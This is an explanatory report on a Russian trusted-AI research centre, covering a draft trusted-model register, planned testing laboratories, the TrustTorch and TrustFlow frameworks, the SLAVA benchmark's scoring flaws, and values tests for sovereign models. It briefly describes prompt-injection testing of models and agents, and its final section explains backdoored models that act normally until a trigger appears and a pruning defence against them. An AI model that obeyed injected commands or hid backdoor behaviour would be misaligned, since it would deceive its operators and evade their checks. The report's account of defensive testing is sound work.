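Group 3 was to finish the register's concept in April 2025, a draft technical specification in August and the design in December. L.A. Vitkova of Gazinformservice, who presented the group's work in 2025, reported that it had a draft architecture and a draft concept, which it had passed to the consortium. No later milestone is documented.

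The register then appeared in a draft AI law, which www1.ru (2026), citing Kommersant, reported on in May 2026. Under the draft, a model could count as trusted only after entering the register, under a procedure set by the government. This was much stricter than Chechulin's idea of an open catalogue, where developers enter their products freely and each state customer chooses the minimum score it will accept.

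Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that the first version of the law covered the whole AI market, while the final one concentrates on large foundation models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) defines these as models with at least 1 billion parameters. Most of the models the centre's platform tests, such as ordinary image classifiers, are far smaller. It is unclear whether the final text includes the trusted register.

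The testing grounds were still a proposal in November 2026. *Доверяй, но взламывай* (Trust, but Hack) (Antipov, 2026) describes a draft concept of trust in AI that a government working group prepared in late October. Independent laboratories would test systems under realistic conditions and report which properties they confirmed and what limits they found. For AI agents, they would check access rights, resistance to attempts to change the agents' instructions, and the agents' ability to undo their own actions. Systems that passed could receive trusted status.

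The group based the concept on the consortium's work, and more than half of the relevant working group came from the consortium's member organisations. The consortium has therefore influenced what the government is considering, though its own 2025 timetable seems to have slipped.

The concept has little legal force so far. The ministry described it as advisory and said it created no new mandatory tests. The government still has to decide the legal status of the testing grounds' operators and of the laboratories' reports. Until then, the reports are only technical documents. According to Vedomosti, the owner of a system would remain responsible for its failures even if the system passed a test. The foundation that administers the consortium said this is because a test confirms a system's properties only within the limits of that test.

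The ministry has moved faster on a separate status for sovereign and national models, which depends on who develops and controls them. On 27 November 2026 CNews reported that the ministry had published draft rules for public discussion. Tserkovny reported in *весной 2027 года в России зарегистрируют как минимум две суверенные модели ИИ* (At Least Two Sovereign AI Models to Be Registered in Russia in Spring 2027) that the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, expected at least two sovereign models to be registered in spring 2027. Shadaev wanted government and critical infrastructure, the customers the trusted register was meant for, to give such models priority.

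### Possible closed work

No contract, payment or direct order from the Academy or the digital ministry to the centre is publicly known, and neither is any classified project. This is weak evidence that none exists, because much of the Academy's field is secret and neither side would describe a classified project in conference slides.

The centre had published its programme two years before the consortium existed, and group 4's plan relied on tools the centre was already building, so the Academy and the ministry did not give the centre its subject through the consortium. Closed contacts before 2022 could still have influenced the programme, but the public documents don't show whether they did.

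## How do technological sovereignty and national security shape its research?

Technological sovereignty is Russia's goal of building, checking and maintaining key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers. Avetisyan usually calls it "technological independence". He has argued for it in two articles in *Vestnik*, the journal of the Academy of Sciences, and his version allows a lot of foreign code.

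### Avetisyan's case for independence

The argument starts from the size of modern software. In his 2024 lecture, Avetisyan puts the Debian operating system at almost 2 billion lines of code, and the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow at more than 7 million and 10 million. Programs this large always contain mistakes, which are very hard to tell from planted backdoors. Hackers, criminals and intelligence services can exploit both. His example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read unencrypted passwords from a server's memory. It appeared in March 2012 and went unnoticed for two years, and by then half a million websites were vulnerable.

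Avetisyan concludes that security requires a scientific base and tools of one's own. Guarding the edge of a network isn't enough, because the flaws are already inside. Keeping a model secret isn't enough either, since an attack that works on one model often works on another.

His earlier article, Avetisyan (2022), *Кибербезопасность в контексте искусственного интеллекта* (Cybersecurity in the Context of Artificial Intelligence), applies this to machine-learning libraries. One known attack used a crafted BMP image to overflow a buffer in OpenCV, an image-processing library. To avoid such problems, he wants developers to analyse the libraries' source code and create trusted versions. He ends by linking this work to Russia's technological independence and security.

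By 2024 he was arguing that even very good technology would not guarantee independence, and that companies also had to cooperate and jointly maintain a repository of trusted software, as the institute and its partners already did for Linux. In September 2023, a government session on AI chaired by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had backed the idea of a repository.

Avetisyan would keep PyTorch and make sure that Russian engineers can check, repair and rebuild it, whereas plain import substitution would replace it with a library written in Russia. His approach is much cheaper and lets Russian researchers keep using the same code as everyone else. It also gives some protection against a cut-off, because a foreign company can't easily take back open code that people have already copied.

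The institute itself relies on international open-source software. According to its 2024 catalogue, open-source software gives lawful, free access to all modern technology, and working in the open helps young researchers become known abroad. The institute's Asperitas cloud is officially registered as Russian software, even though it is built on the international open-source projects OpenStack and Ceph.

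Talisman, the institute's platform for collecting and analysing data, fits the pattern less well. The institute presents it as a counterpart to the American product Palantir Gotham, so it is closer to ordinary import substitution, although it also uses open-source components.

But the argument is incomplete, because being able to maintain foreign code doesn't give Russia control over that code's future development or reduce the country's dependence on foreign hardware. The institute's virtual-desktop platform, for instance, supports Nvidia graphics processors.

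### TrustTorch and TrustFlow

The centre's trusted frameworks are the best test of the idea. TrustTorch is based on Meta's PyTorch and TrustFlow on Google's TensorFlow.

The work on a framework goes roughly like this:

1. The centre takes a particular release of the original library.
2. Static analysis flags suspicious places in the code, and specialists sort the real errors from the false alarms.
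3. Fuzzing runs the code on large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs to see which ones make it fail.
4. The developers fix what they find and report the errors to the library's original developers.
5. Industrial partners test the result.

When Turdakov and colleagues described the programme in 2022, fuzzing had found 7 errors in PyTorch and 1 in TensorFlow, and static analysis had found 13 in PyTorch and 8 in TensorFlow. A customer can't judge how safe the frameworks are from these counts, because a low count can result from a shallow search as well as from good code. The totals also include errors of unknown seriousness, and nobody knows how many errors remain in the millions of lines of code.

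Reporting errors to developers abroad is useful even for a project about sovereignty, because it saves the centre work. If the original developers accept a fix, the next release contains it, and the centre doesn't have to add it again. The fix also protects every other user of PyTorch, including foreign armies and intelligence services. An agency that wanted to exploit these flaws would prefer to keep them secret, so the reporting is some evidence that the project's purpose is defensive, though it can't show that the centre reports everything it finds.

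The process starts again when a new version comes out. ISP RAS reported in 2024 that the centre had released versions of TrustTorch based on PyTorch 1.11.0, 2.0.0 and 2.3.0, and of TrustFlow based on TensorFlow 2.12 and 2.16.1. The gaps between version numbers suggest that the centre checks only some releases. A customer who needs a feature from a skipped release has to wait or use the unchecked original.

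If the American developers stopped publishing their code, Russia would still have working copies and people who know the code. They could check and maintain it, which covers two parts of technological sovereignty. This doesn't show that Russia could build a new framework comparable to PyTorch, but the centre's approach mostly avoids the need to do so.

### Military and other state users

The clearest military link also concerns TrustTorch. According to the 2024 catalogue, one of the centre's main achievements that year was that the framework passed state trials and was recommended for adoption into Armed Forces supply and for serial production by industry.

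This is the institute's own account, and the entry doesn't name the body that ran the trials or describe the tests. A recommendation also doesn't mean the software was purchased. The entry doesn't mention any particular use, and because PyTorch is a general-purpose library, the military could use TrustTorch for tasks as different as recognising targets in drone footage and sorting scanned paperwork. Still, the entry shows that at least one of the centre's products went through a military approval process, which most civilian AI research never does.

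The other documented uses belong to the institute. In 2024 it signed an agreement with Rosfinmonitoring, Russia's financial-intelligence agency, to help develop the national anti-money-laundering system. The catalogue presents the agreement as part of the institute's expert advice to the state and doesn't mention any AI product.

MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university in Moscow, uses Talisman to analyse data on international relations, and has run a joint master's programme with ISP RAS since 2022. The platform collects material from social networks, blogs and news sites, and extracts information from more than 100 languages. ISP RAS also advertises it for finding campaigns that manipulate public opinion, identifying bots and opinion leaders, checking job applicants' personal details and spotting "points of social tension" before conflicts escalate.

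A government could use such functions against foreign propaganda or against its own critics. The catalogue contains no evidence of use against critics, but the product's description as "trusted" doesn't rule it out, because the term refers to whether the software is secure for its owner. The centre also has some connection to Talisman. Avetisyan wrote in 2022 that the centre's programme builds on the institute's industrial technologies, and named Talisman and Asperitas as examples.

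In the same article, Avetisyan mentions finished research projects with the Academy of Cryptography but doesn't describe them. He submitted the article in April 2022, about six months after the centre won its first grant, so the institute probably did most of that work before the centre existed. The institute had therefore worked with the Academy at least two years before the consortium began, which makes some early influence on the centre's programme more plausible, though still undocumented.

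### SLAVA and the values tests

Sovereignty means something different in SLAVA, a benchmark that tests language models on Russian history, politics, society and geography. Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues (2025) hope the benchmark will contribute to "ideological sovereignty". They argue that existing benchmarks either avoid questions whose answers vary between countries or answer them from a non-Russian point of view.

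Eight of the SLAVA paper's nine authors work at the presidential academy RANEPA, and the ninth, Irina Alekseevskaya, is a programmer at the centre. SLAVA is therefore mainly RANEPA's project, although the institute published the paper in its proceedings.

The benchmark has about 14,000 questions. More than 88% of them come from question banks for Russia's school-leaving exam, so the state exam system is the official authority behind most of the answers. Specialists helped write the other questions. The team planned to add questions based on laws and other official documents.

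Each question also has a "provocativeness" score from 1 to 3. One question with a score of 1 asks which of four books dates from the 1920s and 1930s. Another, with a score of 3, asks which states have imposed the most sanctions on Russia, and the right answer is the EU countries and the United States. Many of the published examples are ordinary exam questions that a historian in another country would answer the same way.

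A scoring problem affects the results more than politics does. For questions with several correct options, a model's score is the average of three checks: whether its answer matches the correct one exactly, whether its text contains the correct answer, and whether its answer is at most one character off.

One question in the public part of the benchmark (Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues, 2024, *SLAVA OpenData 2800 v1*) is which of six problems a centre for global ecology might study. The correct options are 1, 2 and 6, so the model should write "126".

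| Model's answer | Exact match | Contains the answer | At most one character off | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is 126 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 125 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

On questions with a single correct option, only an exact match counts, so a model that gives the right answer in a full sentence would score zero, the same as one that picks a wrong option.

This probably explains some strange results. Ten of the 24 models scored below random guessing in the overall ranking. A 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 8.68 out of 100, while the 9-billion-parameter version scored 34.88. The larger model probably failed to answer in the required format, since a gap this large is unlikely to come from weaker knowledge of Russia.

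In late 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2, a Chinese model, ranked first overall with 52.39 points, ahead of Sberbank's GigaChat Pro with 48.43 and YandexGPT Pro with 40.90. Chetvergov and colleagues emphasize that a foreign model won, but averaging by subject or provocativeness instead of question type puts GigaChat Pro first. The Russian companies' own filters may also have blocked up to 5% of the questions, which could explain most or all of GigaChat's gap with Qwen2. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Qwen2 knows more about Russia. Still, the team was willing to publish a result that was awkward for the cause of sovereignty.

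The values tests announced in August 2026 have much bigger consequences. Under the new AI law, a large model that seeks "national" or "sovereign" status must comply with Russian law and with traditional spiritual and moral values. BFM.ru reported that testing would be voluntary, but a company that wants state support or preference in public procurement has a strong reason to volunteer.

Antipov's report of 13 August 2026 describes the draft procedure. A developer first tests its own model and submits the results, with details of the model's architecture and filters. An accredited laboratory reviews them and can run its own checks, including prompt injections, which hide malicious commands in the input to make the model break its rules. The laboratory sends its findings to a government commission, but the digital ministry makes the final decision. FSTEC and the FSB help set the criteria and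 separately check the security of models meant for state information systems.

CNews reported on the same day that officials and companies had agreed to use several approved laboratories instead of a single organisation. The requirements for those laboratories were still being prepared.

There is no sign that the tests use SLAVA. The draft calls for new benchmarks from the state and business. On 13 August, Yandex presented its own concept for a national set of questions and model answers. CNews reported on 17 August that nobody had settled who would control the content, though the industry had suggested a joint commission of officials, companies and experts.

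SLAVA would not be enough for this purpose, because it tests factual knowledge, such as the date of the constitutional referendum. A model can answer those questions correctly and still write an essay that the ministry dislikes. The new tests are supposed to cover ideas such as citizenship, justice and historical memory, and Antipov says the main unsolved problem is turning these into measurable criteria. Experts have proposed a single set of test queries, requirements for reproducible results and rules for retesting a model after an update. Resistance to prompt injection is easier to measure and closer to the centre's usual work on attacks.

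### Foreign partners and medicine

National security is probably not the centre's only concern, given its foreign partners. The institute's laboratory with Samsung worked on the security of the Android and Tizen operating systems and, later, on AI for software engineering. In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Avetisyan said a long-term Samsung contract on interpreting machine-learning models was still under way, mentioning it in the same sentence as the projects with the Academy of Cryptography.

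It is unclear how long the foreign partnerships lasted. The 2024 catalogue gives the opening dates of the Samsung and Huawei laboratories but includes neither in its examples of current laboratories. In 2022, Avetisyan called for more international cooperation, "first of all" within the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc of Russia and some of its neighbours.

Scientific contacts are broader than that. In a 2024 lecture, Avetisyan cited papers by the centre's federated learning group at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. Federated learning trains one model on data held in several places without moving the data. The group, led by the mathematician Alexander Gasnikov, reported cutting the communication required by up to 15 times and making training up to five times faster. A military or intelligence service could use such methods, but so could a hospital or bank,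 and anyone can read the papers.

Hospitals are the better-documented users. In 2024 the institute, Yandex and Sechenov University, a medical university in Moscow, used federated learning to train a model that detects atrial fibrillation, a common heart-rhythm disorder, in electrocardiograms. The partners shared the results of their training rounds but not the patients' recordings. Another of the institute's models analysed tens of thousands of electrocardiograms from Moscow's ambulance service, and by 2024 the institute was registering that model as a medical device.

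These projects belong to the institute's digital medicine centre, so they are stronger evidence about the institute than about the trusted AI centre. But the trusted AI centre has medical partners, and its programme includes benchmarks from medicine and sociology as well as information security. "Security" in this research often means protecting patients or customers, including their privacy, which is the problem federated learning addresses.

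### Attacks, leaks and bias, or loss of control?

The centre's published programme is mostly about attacks on AI systems and about systems that fail or treat people unfairly. Besides the attacks named in the original programme, the 2024 list of tools covers model theft and leaks of training data, and it includes tools for finding and removing bias. The 2024 lecture adds watermarks for AI-generated content.

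Neither the programme nor the list of tools covers models that deceive their developers, or loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Individual papers may still cover these subjects, since Math-Net.Ru lists hundreds under the centre. Alekseevskaya's research interests, for example, include the alignment of language models and attacks on them.

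Some of the existing work could also be useful against deceptive models. A model with a backdoor behaves normally in tests and misbehaves when its input contains a trigger, which looks much like deception from the outside. One defence that Avetisyan discusses removes neurons that rarely activate, because they may encode the trigger. But that defence is based on the assumption that an attacker put something in the model, and it might miss unwanted behaviour that developed in ordinary training and is spread across the whole network.

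Avetisyan's view of AI helps explain the centre's priorities. In early 2024 he described AI as a complex technology without agency of its own, and thought machines with human-level general intelligence were possible only in the very distant future. That forecast now looks wrong. Someone with these views will worry about people poisoning the data and have little reason to study what goals the model itself might develop. The federal AI project had also planned a separate centre for "strong" AI, so its officials may have seen such questions as that centre's job.

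He also wrote in 2022 that it was still an open question whether the proposed defences against attacks would work in real systems, and that attacks under the most-studied assumptions rarely succeed in practice. The centre responded by developing more realistic models of the attacker and working on tasks such as finding objects in a scene, which are closer to real use than classifying single pictures.
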